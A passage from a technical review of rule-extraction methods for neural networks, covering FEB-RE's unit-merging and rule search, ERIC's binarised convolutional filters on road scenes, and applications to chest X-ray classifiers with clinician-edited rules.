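The sum runs over the units of the feature layer, and c, set to 0.5, controls the strength of the penalty. Each unit adds its distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so a unit at 0.9 adds 0.1 and a unit at 0.5 adds the maximum, 0.5. Ishikawa proposed this penalty in 1996 under the name hidden unit clarification.

The evidence that it improves rules comes from a much smaller problem. Hurnjoo Lee and Hyeoncheol Kim (2018), in *인공 신경망에서 은닉 유닛 명확화를 이용한 효율적인 규칙추출 방법*, a Korean-language paper on rule extraction with this penalty, trained a network to tell three species of iris apart. (Hurnjoo Lee and Eun-Hun Lee are different people.) They divided each of four flower measurements into three ranges, which gave 12 on-or-off inputs, and used four hidden units. One of the extracted rules was correct for only 20 percent of the flowers it applied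 to, and another was correct for all of them. The hidden activations of one flower under each rule were:

| Rule | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Σ min(1 − h, h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% accurate | 0.103 | 0.423 | 0.539 | 0.485 | 1.472 |
| 100% accurate | 0.067 | 0.859 | 0.087 | 0.950 | 0.345 |

With a threshold of 0.5, unit 3 of the first flower is on and unit 4 is off, although their activations are nearly the same. Across the whole rule set, Hurnjoo Lee and Kim found that most activations lay between 0.3 and 0.7 for rules with an accuracy below 75 percent, while none did for the other rules.

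They then trained the network with the penalty for another 2,000 passes through the data. The average number of rules was 61.62 at c = 1.6, compared with 88.12 at c = 0. The rules still covered every flower, and their accuracy rose. Lee and Kim do not compare FEB-RE's results with c = 0, so it is unknown how much the penalty helps on images or whether it reduces accuracy. Because FEB-RE uses this penalty, an existing network would need further training before FEB-RE could explain it, and a sigmoid layer if it lacked one.

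### Correlation maps

To draw a feature, Lee and Kim calculate the Pearson correlation between the unit's activation and the brightness of each pixel over all the training images. For unit h and pixel p,

ρ(h, p) = Σ (hⱼ − h̄)(pⱼ − p̄) / √( Σ (hⱼ − h̄)² · Σ (pⱼ − p̄)² )

where hⱼ and pⱼ are the values for training image j, and h̄ and p̄ are their averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. Arranged as a 28 by 28 picture, the 784 correlations form the unit's activation map. Red marks pixels that tend to be bright when the unit is on, blue marks pixels that tend to be dark, and yellow marks pixels with no correlation.

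Suppose a unit is on for every handwritten 1 and off for every 0. Pixels in the middle of the image are bright in a 1 and dark in a 0, so the map has a red stroke down the centre. The map is blue around the stroke, where the ring of the 0 passes. Unlike a class activation map, which is computed for one image, this map describes the unit's behaviour over the whole training set.

A high correlation between a pixel and a unit shows only association, though Lee and Kim interpret it as an effect of the pixel on the unit. Neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke are usually bright together, so a pixel can correlate strongly with a unit even if changing that pixel alone would barely affect the unit. A unit that responds to two different shapes also gets a single map with both shapes overlaid. Lee and Kim did not change any pixels to check the maps.

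### Merging duplicates and opposites

Networks often learn the same feature several times. In a network that Lee and Kim trained on the digits 0, 1 and 5, five of the 20 feature units were duplicates of one another, and four others formed a second such group. This does no harm to the classification, but it fills the rules with repeated conditions. Lee and Kim measure the similarity of units a and b over l training images as

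S(a, b) = 1 − (1/l) Σ |a(xᵢ) − b(xᵢ)|

Units with a similarity above 0.9 count as duplicates. Units with a similarity below 0.1 count as opposites, which means that one is on when the other is off. Four invented images show both cases:

| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
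| 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

A and B differ by 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, an average of 0.025, so their similarity is 0.975 and they are duplicates. A and C differ by 0.925 on average, so their similarity is 0.075 and they are opposites. A and D agree on two images and disagree on two, so their similarity is about 0.53 and D stays as it is.

Lee and Kim merge a group of duplicate units into one new unit by averaging the duplicates' incoming weights and summing their outgoing weights. Suppose A and B have outgoing weights of 2 and 1.5 for the class "one". On image 1, they add 2 × 0.98 + 1.5 × 0.95 = 3.385 to the class score. If the constants are averaged too, the new unit has an activation of 0.968 and an outgoing weight of 3.5, so it adds 3.389, which is almost the same.

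For opposites, Lee and Kim keep the incoming weights of one unit, because they found that the weights of opposite units are not mirror images of each other. They then reverse the sign of the other unit's outgoing weights and add them to those of the unit they keep. They don't derive this step, but a line of algebra shows where the change of sign comes from. Let a be the activation of the unit that stays, b that of the unit that goes, and vₐ and v_b their outgoing weights for one class. If b is close to 1 − a, then

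vₐ · a + v_b · b ≈ vₐ · a + v_b · (1 − a) = (vₐ − v_b) · a + v_b

The outgoing weight becomes vₐ − v_b, as in Lee and Kim's procedure. The algebra also leaves a constant, v_b, which must be added to the class's bias, the fixed number in its score. Lee and Kim do not mention this adjustment. If C has an outgoing weight of −2 for "one", merging it into the new unit raises that unit's weight from 3.5 to 5.5 and lowers the bias by 2. On image 1, the units' contribution is 3.33 before and after the merge. Without the change to the bias, it would rise to 5.33. Leaving out v_b could change the network's answer, because the error would differ from class to class.

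A weakness of the similarity measure is that it counts two units as agreeing whenever both are off. Two units that are each on for 4 percent of the images, but never for the same ones, differ on only 8 percent of the images. Their similarity is therefore 0.92, and FEB-RE would merge them. This is less likely with ten classes of equal size, where two units that each detect a different class have a similarity of 0.8. The problem is more likely in a network for hundreds of scenes, where many useful features are rare. In the published peer reviews of *Feature-Based Interpretation of the Deep Neural Network*, a reviewer asked whether the measure is adequate. Lee and Kim replied that it was enough for the simple images they used and that more complex data may need another.

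### Two ways to make the rules

Once only a few features remain, each nearly on or off, FEB-RE extracts rules that connect them to the classes. Lee and Kim tried two existing methods for this, one based on the network's weights and the other on its activations.

The first is ordered-attribute search (OAS), which looks for conditions that are enough to activate an output unit. Kim (2000) designed OAS, described in *Computationally Efficient Heuristics for If-Then Rule Extraction from Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, to reduce the computation needed to search through combinations of inputs. Lee and Kim accept a combination if the sigmoid of its total is at least 0.8, which requires a total of at least 1.39.

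Suppose the output unit for "trousers" has a bias of −1, a weight of 4 for a "legs" feature, −2 for "sleeves" and −1 for "handle". A simplified search goes as follows:

1. Sort the features by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign: legs, sleeves, handle.
2. Try the strongest single condition, "legs is on". In the worst case, sleeves and handle are on too, and the total is −1 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 0. This is too low, and every other single condition would do worse.
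3. Try the two strongest conditions, "legs is on" and "sleeves is off". In the worst case, the total is −1 + 4 − 1 = 2, which passes.
4. Try the other pairs. "Legs is on" and "handle is off" gives 1 in the worst case, which fails, and so does the last pair.

The resulting rule is "if legs is on and sleeves is off, the class is 'trousers'". Lee and Kim keep only rules of the same length as the first one found, because longer rules are harder to read. The test covers one class at a time, so a rule can pass it even though another class has a higher score. Merging features first makes the search much shorter, because there are about 10 billion ways to choose ten features out of 50 but only 8,008 to choose ten out of 16.

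The second method is CRED (Sato and Tsukimoto, 2001), as described in *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016). CRED runs the training data through the network, records the hidden activations, and uses the standard algorithm C4.5 to fit a decision tree that predicts the class from them. The tree splits the examples repeatedly, each time comparing one unit's activation with a threshold. Each path from the top of the tree to a class is a rule, such as "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, the class is 1".

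In its original form, CRED then fits more trees to express each of these conditions in terms of the inputs. FEB-RE does not need those trees because the correlation maps show what each feature looks like, and this saves a great deal of computation. Zilke and colleagues extended CRED to networks with several hidden layers by fitting trees for every layer. They tested this on a network that separates the digit 1 from other digits and has hidden layers of only ten and five units. Of 21 attempts, 4 succeeded, 7 ran out of memory and 10 exceeded the 24-hour limit. Attempts succeeded only when they had first pruned the network's inputs. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives an exponential running time for both this method and a faster successor, REM-D.

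### What merging did to the networks and the rules

Lee and Kim measured the effect of each merging step on the three ten-class networks. They counted rules with OAS.

| Data | Network | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | original | 50 | 99.70% | 97.90% | – |
| | duplicates merged | 18 | 97.68% | 95.60% | 335 |
| | opposites merged | 16 | 92.18% | 90.68% | 78 |
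| | retrained | 16 | 99.72% | 97.75% | 70 |
| notMNIST | original | 50 | 98.10% | 97.36% | – |
| | duplicates merged | 18 | 96.77% | 95.86% | 737 |
| | opposites merged | 15 | 91.18% | 90.65% | 103 |
| | retrained | 15 | 97.65% | 96.26% | 75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | original | 50 | 93.32% | 88.98% | – |
| | duplicates merged | 20 | 86.97% | 83.56% | 3,368 |
| | opposites merged | 16 | 80.91% | 79.14% | 223 |
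| | retrained | 16 | 92.77% | 88.27% | 165 |

Merging duplicates made the feature layer 60 to 64 percent smaller. Lee and Kim call the loss of accuracy slight, which fits MNIST and notMNIST better than Fashion-MNIST, where training accuracy fell by more than 6 percentage points. They chose a merging threshold of 0.9 as a compromise. At 0.95, between 31 and 38 features remained. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 left only 10 to 12, but training accuracy on Fashion-MNIST dropped to 82.02 percent.

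Merging opposites removed only two to four more units but lowered training accuracy by another 5.5 to 6.1 points. Lee and Kim suggest that training does not make the weights of opposite units truly opposite. Inexact opposites alone seem unlikely to cause such a large loss, because when the similarity of two units is below 0.1, b differs from 1 − a by less than 0.1 on average, the same margin allowed between duplicates. An uncorrected bias could explain the loss, and retraining could repair it quickly. One pass through the training data did bring training accuracy back to within 0.6 points of the original network's, and test accuracy to within 1.1 points.

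OAS ran out of memory or time on the original networks. After the first merging step, it produced hundreds or thousands of rules, and the second step reduced that number by a factor of 4.3 on MNIST, 7.2 on notMNIST and 15.1 on Fashion-MNIST. (Lee and Kim's text gives the range as 4 to 17.) Retraining further reduced the number of rules without removing any features, which Lee and Kim attribute to more extreme weights.

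The rules also became shorter. In the network for the letters B, D, F and I, merging duplicates reduced the features from 16 to 7, and merging opposites left 5. Lee and Kim show one rule from each stage, with 10, 5 and 3 conditions. The first included the overlapping conditions "H₆ is on", "H₇ is off" and "H₉ is on". The second still had "H₂ is on" and "H₃ is off", which are nearly the same condition because H₂ and H₃ are opposites. The third had no overlapping conditions.

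Three pictures are easy to understand, but this network classifies only four letters. When a reviewer objected that the examples used only four of the ten classes, Lee and Kim replied that the rules for all ten were too long to show in the main text, and they added some to an appendix. They report the number of rules but not the total number of conditions, so the size of the rule set for ten classes is unknown.

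### Why CRED wins on training images and loses on random ones

Lee and Kim then compared OAS and CRED on the merged and retrained networks. They measured accuracy and fidelity on the training images. The last column gives fidelity on artificial images that they generated from the rules.

| Data | Method | Rules | Accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 classes | OAS | 29 | 99.65% | 99.67% | 95.84% |
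| | CRED | 16 | 99.96% | 99.97% | 69.64% |
| MNIST, 10 classes | OAS | 70 | 98.20% | 98.19% | 91.46% |
| | CRED | 38 | 99.77% | 99.78% | 48.79% |
| notMNIST, 4 classes | OAS | 28 | 98.71% | 98.89% | 98.20% |
| | CRED | 14 | 99.43% | 99.23% | 73.99% |
| notMNIST, 10 classes | OAS | 75 | 97.65% | 97.89% | 95.11% |
| | CRED | 42 | 99.25% | 97.14% | 64.59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 classes | OAS | 26 | 97.59% | 97.60% | 92.30% |
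| | CRED | 14 | 99.69% | 99.98% | 67.86% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 classes | OAS | 165 | 92.77% | 92.92% | 84.97% |
| | CRED | 52 | 94.54% | 95.06% | 43.72% |

On the training images, CRED is more accurate than OAS in all six comparisons and needs about half as many rules or fewer. Its fidelity, or agreement with the network, is also higher in five. The exception is notMNIST with ten classes, where CRED's rules match the correct labels on 99.25 percent of the images but match the network's predictions on only 97.14 percent, which is lower than OAS's fidelity.

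CRED fits its trees to the training images, so a test on those same images favours it. A reviewer objected that measuring accuracy and fidelity this way "heavily favors overfitted networks". Lee and Kim answered that they wanted to describe what the network had learned from its training data, and that the network's test accuracy showed it was not overfitted. This does not address the trees, which can overfit even if the network does not. Lee and Kim do not report the rules' accuracy or fidelity on the test images.

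It is also unclear which network the fidelity figures refer to. Lee and Kim define fidelity as agreement with the original model. The original notMNIST network is 98.10 percent accurate, so it is wrong on 1.90 percent of the training images, while CRED's rules are wrong on 0.75 percent. The two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which is at most 2.65 percent of the images, so fidelity should be at least 97.35 percent. The reported 97.14 percent is too low for that network but possible for the merged and retrained one, which is 97.65 percent accurate. If Lee and Kim used the merged network, the figures do not account for any difference between the original network and the simplified one.

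The random images test the rules outside the training data. A rule implies that the features it leaves out make no difference to the classification. To check this, Lee and Kim built images from the correlation maps of the features in a rule and added the maps of all the other features with random weights between −1 and 1. They generated 200,000 images from the rules of each method and compared the network's classifications with those of the rules. OAS did better on all six datasets. In the two worst cases, CRED's rules disagreed with the network on more than half of the images.

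The invented trousers example shows why. If no training image has both legs and sleeves, "legs is on" is enough to identify trousers, and a tree doesn't need a second condition. But the network still has a weight of −2 for sleeves, so when a random image turns both features on, the score for "trousers" falls and the network may output "top" instead. OAS derives its rule from the weights, so the rule includes "sleeves is off" even if the training data never required it. Lee and Kim found a case like this in the four-class clothing network, where CRED's rule for trousers had the single condition "H₂ is on" and OAS's rule had two further conditions, on H₀ and H₃.

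The test is harder on CRED than on OAS, though, because each method had to classify images made from its own rules. In the clothing examples that Lee and Kim show, CRED's rules have one or two conditions and OAS's have three or four, so more of the features in CRED's images vary at random. The images are also mixtures of correlation maps that look little like real clothes or digits. The results are good evidence that CRED's rules omit conditions that affect the network's output, but they do not measure how often this would cause errors on new photographs of clothes.

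Lee and Kim recommend OAS for understanding how the network decides, and CRED for shorter explanations when new data will resemble the training data. They are less careful about this difference when they interpret the pictures. In the combined map for OAS's "top" rule, the body of the garment counts slightly against the class, which they call inaccurate from a human point of view. But a network may well use evidence that makes no sense to people, and an explanation should show that evidence even if the resulting map looks odd.

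### Removing rules instead of units

Merging changes the network before the search for rules begins. Hurnjoo Lee and Kim returned to the iris data in *Uncertainty of Rules Extracted from Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), but this time they deleted rules after extracting them. They chose which rules to delete using critical data routing paths, a technique that Wang, Su and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018).

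Wang and colleagues multiply the output of every filter by an adjustable number called a gate, which starts at 1. For a given image, the method adjusts the gates over 30 steps to make their sum small while keeping the network's output close to the original. The filters whose gates remain above zero form the path. In VGG16, the paths contained 13.5 percent of the filters on average and left the network's top prediction unchanged.

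Hurnjoo Lee and Kim calculated gates for each species of iris instead of each flower, and deleted every rule that used a unit with a gate below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0 to 0.15, the average number of rules fell from 99 to 22, a larger reduction than the penalty achieved. The accuracy of the rules fell only from 95.8 to 95.1 percent, but the share of flowers covered by at least one rule also fell, from 99.3 to 98.1 percent.

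However, a small set of units that reproduces the network's answer may not be the set that produced it. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that removing some units can activate others that were previously off. Khakzar and colleagues applied Wang's method to VGG16 on 1,000 images and kept the top 10 percent of units. About 8 percent of these had been inactive in the original network for the same image. The figure was about 69 percent with a pruning procedure they designed to exploit the problem. A rule that depends on such a unit describes the pruned network but not the original. Hurnjoo Lee and Kim did not check whether this happened in the iris network.

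### Why FEB-RE does not carry over to photographs

A reviewer also objected that fully connected networks can process only low-resolution images. The first hidden layer of Lee and Kim's ten-class networks has 784 × 400 = 313,600 weights. With VGG16's 150,528 inputs, a layer of 400 units would have about 60 million. The reviewer recommended rejecting the paper. Lee and Kim replied that they aimed to interpret networks through high-level features rather than to explain images, and called the work a first step towards convolutional networks.

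They told another reviewer that correlation maps suit units connected to every input, and that the method would need modification for convolutional units, which respond to a local area. Position is also a problem. MNIST digits are centred, so a given pixel usually has a similar role in different images of the same digit. But a bed can be anywhere in a photograph, so a map of correlations with single pixels would average over all the positions and probably show only a blur.

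The merging and rule-making steps use one activation per feature for each image and do not use pixel positions. A convolutional filter can provide that activation once its feature map is reduced to a single number.

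## Rules over filters that are on or off: ERIC

ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions) reduces each feature map to the sum of its activations and extracts rules about which filters have a high sum. Townsend and colleagues designed it for trained convolutional networks, and it does not change their weights, whereas FEB-RE needs a penalty during training.

A researcher chooses a convolutional layer as the entry point. The network processes an image up to that layer, and the rules replace all later layers, including the fully connected ones. Townsend and colleagues call ERIC mostly decompositional, because the rules describe individual filters, and partly pedagogical, because it treats the layers it skips as black boxes.

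### Turning a filter on or off

For filter k, ERIC calculates the L1 norm of the feature map, which is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers:

nₖ = Σ |aₖ(i, j)|

The threshold θₖ is the average of nₖ over the training images, and the filter is on for an image if nₖ > θₖ. In VGG16 the activations are never negative, so the L1 norm is their sum. If a pooling layer comes next, ERIC uses the pooled map. Townsend and colleagues also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which gives more weight to strong activations at a few positions. The L1 norm gave higher fidelity.

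Suppose a filter responds to crowds and has these norms on eight training images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 30 | 50 |
| State | off | off | off | off | off | on | on | on |

The norms add up to 120, so the threshold is 15. Images 5 and 6 have almost the same norm but opposite states. Images 6 and 8 have the same state, although the filter is three times as active in image 8. The network keeps this difference, so if a later layer gave the norm a weight of 0.1 for "street", the filter would add 1.6 to the class score for image 6 and 5 for image 8. On a busy street, it might take the full 5 to outweigh the trees along the pavement, but a rule can only use the fact that the crowd filter is on.

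The sum also doesn't show how the activation is spread over the image. A norm of 16 can come from one position with an activation of 16, which may be a tight group of people, or from 16 positions with an activation of 1 each, which might be noise.

The threshold also depends on the training images. If a ninth image with a norm of 150 were added to the other eight, the average would rise to 30, and the filter would switch to off for images 6 and 7 even though they had not changed.

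A condition such as "crowd is off" therefore means that the filter is no more active than average, which is weaker than saying that no crowd is present. The difference hardly matters for a rare feature, because the filter's norm is near zero on most images. But if a sky filter has norms between 90 and 110 on every photograph, it will be off for about half of the photographs, even though they all show sky.

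### From filter states to rules

For each class, ERIC builds a decision tree that predicts whether the network will choose that class. The tree learns from the on-or-off states of all the filters for each training image. Its target is the network's answer, not the correct label, so it also learns to reproduce the network's mistakes.

The algorithm resembles C4.5, which CRED also uses, but chooses its splits with the Gini index instead of entropy because this raised fidelity slightly in early tests. The Gini index measures how mixed a group of images is:

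G = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of each outcome in the group. If every image has the same outcome, G is 0. Suppose the network answers "street" for 30 of 90 images, so that G is 0.44. The crowd filter is on for 30 images, of which 25 are streets, and off for 60, of which 5 are streets. G is 0.28 among the images with the filter on and 0.15 among the rest, and the average, weighted by the number of images, is 0.19. The algorithm calculates this average for every filter, splits on the filter with the lowest, and repeats the procedure within each group.

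Two settings keep the tree small. The depth limit d restricts the number of successive splits, and a rule can have at most d + 1 conditions. The stopping ratio α ends a branch when a new group would be too small compared with the group it came from. With α = 0.01, a group of 500 images cannot split off a group of fewer than five. If a final group still contains different outcomes, the most common one becomes the rule's conclusion.

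Each path through the tree is a rule, and ERIC then merges rules where it can. If "crowd on and grass on" and "crowd on and grass off" both lead to "street", the grass filter makes no difference, so ERIC replaces the two rules with a single rule whose condition is "crowd on".

ERIC needs no rules for when a class is absent, because it treats every class as false unless a rule makes it true. An image that satisfies no rule gets no class. An image can also satisfy rules for two classes, since each class has its own tree. Townsend and colleagues print six of the rules for desert roads, forest roads and streets. One of the street rules and one of the forest-road rules have conditions that don't conflict with each other, so a photograph could satisfy both, and the paper gives no way to choose between the two classes.

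### Naming the filters by hand

At this stage the filters have only arbitrary codes, such as LW and SG. Townsend and colleagues named a filter by eye, after looking at the ten training images for which its norm was highest. The later system NeSyFOLD automates this step.

Some labels were easy to choose. The top images for three filters were all streets, but one set showed crowds, another cars and the third walls with little in front of them. Other filters separated desert roads with cliffs from those with bends or patches of grass. The training labels only named the scenes, so the network had learned these finer distinctions by itself.

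The filters for forests were harder to tell apart. One seemed to respond to tree trunks and another to treetops. Townsend and colleagues named a third "grey" because some of its images had large grey areas. The images for a fourth seemed to share something in the middle of the picture, which was a car in two images, a lake in one and planks of wood in another. They called this filter "TreesMisc" and suggested that it might detect a regularity for which people have no word yet. It might equally have several unrelated meanings. ERIC assumes that each filter stands for one concept, which Townsend and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

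Townsend and colleagues did not mark which part of each photograph activated the filter, and they did not check images with norms just above the threshold.

### Results on road scenes

The photographs came from Places365, a collection covering 365 kinds of scene. Townsend and colleagues used five of them: desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. They trained a VGG16 network from scratch on each of the ten possible sets of three scenes, then extracted rules from each of the last six convolutional layers, with depth limits from 1 to 5.

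Deeper trees were more accurate and had higher fidelity, but had more conditions. Later layers generally gave better rules because their filters detect more distinctive patterns and the rules replace fewer of the network's layers. The tenth layer did better than expected from this trend. Pooling follows both the tenth and the thirteenth layers, so Townsend and colleagues suggest that pooling a map before binarising it may help.

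The best results came from the last convolutional layer with a depth limit of 5. The table gives accuracy on the validation images for these settings.

| Scenes | Network | Rules | Loss (points) | Number of rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| desert, forest, highway | 80.8% | 80.7% | 0.1 | 36 | 196 |
| driveway, forest, highway | 82.5% | 80.0% | 2.5 | 31 | 167 |
| desert, forest, street | 94.8% | 89.4% | 5.4 | 25 | 127 |
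| desert, highway, street | 84.9% | 78.0% | 6.9 | 36 | 194 |
| desert, driveway, forest | 88.5% | 79.7% | 8.8 | 31 | 171 |
| desert, driveway, highway | 82.7% | 73.5% | 9.2 | 32 | 176 |
| driveway, highway, street | 88.0% | 76.7% | 11.3 | 36 | 197 |
| forest, highway, street | 86.9% | 71.2% | 15.7 | 34 | 185 |
| desert, driveway, street | 92.9% | 74.9% | 18.0 | 34 | 183 |
| driveway, forest, street | 89.7% | 68.9% | 20.8 | 33 | 181 |

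The average loss is 9.9 points. The rules were most accurate on desert roads, forest roads and streets, where they use only 33 of the layer's 512 filters. With so few filters, it is feasible to name them by hand. Townsend and colleagues also regard the small number as a benefit in its own right, because researchers can see which filters to inspect.

All three sets that contain both driveways and streets lost more than 11 points, but only one of the other seven did. The networks themselves classified these sets with 88.0 to 92.9 percent accuracy. Driveways and streets both contain houses, cars and paving, so the network may distinguish them by how strongly certain filters respond, and binarisation removes that information. Townsend and colleagues did not test this explanation.

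The rules for desert, forest and highway lost only 0.1 points because the network did much worse on new photographs than on its training images. Its accuracy fell by 14 points, from 95.0 percent, while that of the rules fell by only 4, from 85.0 percent. Over all ten sets, the average loss on training images is 17.3 points. The rules seem to miss much of what the networks memorised about particular training photographs, but this doesn't make them less accurate on new ones. Despite their nearly equal accuracy, the desert, forest and highway network and its rules could disagree on up to 38.5 percent of the validation images. Townsend and colleagues plot average fidelity but don't list it for each set of scenes.

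### Rules for several layers

ERIC can also explain the filters. For example, a tree for the crowd filter would use the states of the filters one layer earlier to predict whether the crowd filter is on. Its rules might show that the network recognises a crowd from heads and legs. The filters predicted by one layer's rules become the conditions in the next layer's rules, up to the rules for the class.

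Townsend and colleagues tried this on the desert, forest and street network, starting with the thirteenth layer and adding one earlier layer at a time back to the eighth. They raised α to 0.1 to stop branches sooner. The number of conditions still grew exponentially, and accuracy fell with each added layer, though they considered it reasonable throughout.

Both effects have simple causes. An added layer has up to 512 filters, and each needs its own tree. Errors also accumulate. If the rules predict each filter's state correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five conditions in a rule will be correct 77 percent of the time. A reader who wants to know what "crowd" consists of might do better to look at the filter's weights, as Olah and colleagues did for cars and wheels.

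### A rule that no person would use

The shortest of the six printed rules classifies an image as "street" if crowd is on and grass is off. Nobody would define a street this way, since people also gather on beaches and in stadiums, and some streets have grass verges. Townsend and colleagues argue that the rule is still reasonable for a network trained only on images of streets, forest roads and desert roads, because crowds are rare on the last two. In their view, an explanation of how a machine reaches its answers does not have to resemble human reasoning.

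The label "grass" makes the rule look stranger than it is, because the images it describes mostly show deserts with patches of grass. "If there is a crowd and the place does not look like a grassy desert, it is a street" is closer to what the filters detect, and is a sensible way to separate three kinds of road.

A less convincing example is a rule for "forest" that requires the tree-trunk, treetop and grass filters all to be off and two other filters to be on. A reader who takes the labels literally will wrongly conclude that a forest has no trees. A filter counts as off when it is no more active than average, so an image of a forest road with a few thin trees could satisfy the rule.

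Odd rules are useful because they can predict odd mistakes. The crowd rule suggests that the network will mistake a forest road for a street if people are walking on it and there is no grass. Townsend and colleagues show such a photograph, which both the rules and the network classify as a street. Another photograph shows a forest road with few trees and some grass beside it, and both classify it as a desert road. The rule that gives this classification requires grass to be on and three tree filters to be off.

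The third shared mistake is a street that both classify as a forest. Trees hide the walls of its houses, and the rule that Townsend and colleagues quote requires treetops to be on and walls to be off. However, their table lists different conditions under that rule's number, so it is uncertain which rule applied.

Three chosen photographs are weak evidence that the rules capture the causes of the network's errors. When an image has only two possible wrong answers, two classifiers that are both wrong will often agree by chance. The tree also found its conditions by association, so the network's score for "street" could depend mostly on cars and walls. Switching off the crowd filter and classifying the photograph of the forest road again would have shown whether that filter caused the error. A rule that no person would use can be a good explanation if it passes such a test, but an untested rule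 is only known to summarize the training images well.

### Chest X-rays and a filter for greyness

In medicine, an unexpected condition in a rule may mean that the network is using the wrong evidence. Ngan, d'Avila Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied ERIC to X-rays of patients with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lungs and the chest wall. They used 400 X-rays for training and 80 for validation, half of them from healthy people. For a second task, they replaced the effusion images with X-rays of patients with COVID-19. The third task was to classify photographs of celebrities' faces as female or male.

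The networks were versions of VGG16 trained with Elite BackProp, a method that ties each class to a small number of filters. Rules with at most three conditions were enough for high fidelity:

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 93.0% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| Pleural effusion | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| COVID-19 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The X-ray rules lose much less accuracy than most of the road-scene rules, but the X-ray tasks are easier to summarise. They have two classes instead of three, and every X-ray shows the same body parts in roughly the same places.

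This alignment also allows a better way to name filters. Ngan and colleagues averaged the feature maps of the ten images with the highest norms to show where in the chest the filter is usually active. They then compared the images with the highest norms to those with the lowest, so that they could describe both "on" and "off". In the face network, one filter was on for angular jawbones and off for rounder ones.

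For X-rays, the description of a filter's "off" state can matter more than the description of its "on" state. Filter DH was most active when the edges of the lungs were clear and least active when they were hazy. One extracted rule is "if DH is off, then effusion". The description of "off" shows that this rule infers fluid from haze at the edges of the lungs, which makes medical sense, and not just from a missing feature. A rule for healthy patients requires DH to be on and two other filters to be off, one that responds to an enlarged or hazy heart region and one that responds to fluid at the lower left.

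About two thirds of the filters in the effusion networks had no clear region, and Ngan and colleagues grouped them as "redundant". One such filter, MC, appeared in the rules for COVID-19. It was on for sharp X-rays with a black background and off for greyer ones. If MC was on, the rules classified the patient as healthy with no further condition. If it was off, the classification also depended on whether there was haze in the lungs.

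Because greyness is not a symptom, the filter probably detected a difference between the image collections. The healthy X-rays came from CheXpert and the COVID-19 X-rays from another collection. Ngan and colleagues had anticipated this risk and adjusted the contrast of all the images beforehand, but the difference remained. The problem did not show in the accuracy or fidelity of the COVID-19 rules, which were the highest of the three tasks. It was found by looking at what the filter in the rule responded to.

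Ngan and colleagues conclude that the network used greyness incorrectly, perhaps as a shortcut. Their ablation results make this less certain, because accuracy barely changed when they set all the redundant filters in the COVID-19 networks to zero, which should include MC. Other filters may also have responded to greyness, or the networks may have had enough evidence from the lungs without it. The rule is a good reason to suspect the data, but it doesn't prove that the network depended on MC.

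### What happened when a clinician changed the rules

In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) let a medical professional edit the rules. They trained a new VGG16 network on effusion X-rays, again with 400 images for training and 80 for validation. To name the filters, they used a second model that outlines nine regions of the chest. They named a filter after a region if the filter's active area overlapped that region well enough in more than 70 percent of the images.

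Of the five filters in the extracted rules, one was active at the upper mediastinum (the upper middle of the chest, between the lungs), one at the outline of the heart, and two at the right collarbone. The fifth, PA, had no clear region. Effusion usually appears low in the chest, and the clinician found no meaningful connection between it and the collarbone filters or PA. Ngan and colleagues note that the collarbone may reveal how the patient was positioned, which is information about the X-ray procedure rather than about fluid.

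The clinician removed these three filters and added two for the left and right hilar regions, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. ERIC's tree algorithm then produced new rules from the four approved filters, including these:

- if the upper mediastinum is clear and the outline of the heart is not obscured, the patient is healthy;
- if the upper mediastinum and the left hilar region are both hazy, the patient has an effusion;
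- if the upper mediastinum is hazy, the left hilar region clear and the right one hazy, the patient has an effusion;
- if the upper mediastinum is hazy but both hilar regions are clear, the patient is healthy.

Such rules can help a doctor check a particular diagnosis. In one healthy patient, whiteness in the upper mediastinum and poor visibility in the left hilar region led to a false diagnosis of effusion, and the rule would show the doctor which areas to check again. Grad-CAM maps of the same X-rays highlighted the middle of the chest for both healthy and ill patients, but didn't show what about that area mattered.

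The table compares the rule sets. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an effusion whom the rules identify, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom they classify as healthy. The validation figures come from a later paper on the same rules, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2024). According to that paper, the other figures are for the training images.

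| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.0% | 97.5% | – | 92.5% |
| Extracted rules | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% | 92.5% |
| Rules after the clinician's changes | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| The same with another heart filter | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% | – |
| Rules from filters with no region | 48.5% | 64.0% | – | – |

With the clinician's changes, the rules classify one more healthy patient correctly out of 200 in the training set, and 75 instead of 74 images out of 80 in the validation set. It is fair to conclude that the medically sensible rules are about as accurate as the original ones, but not that they are better.

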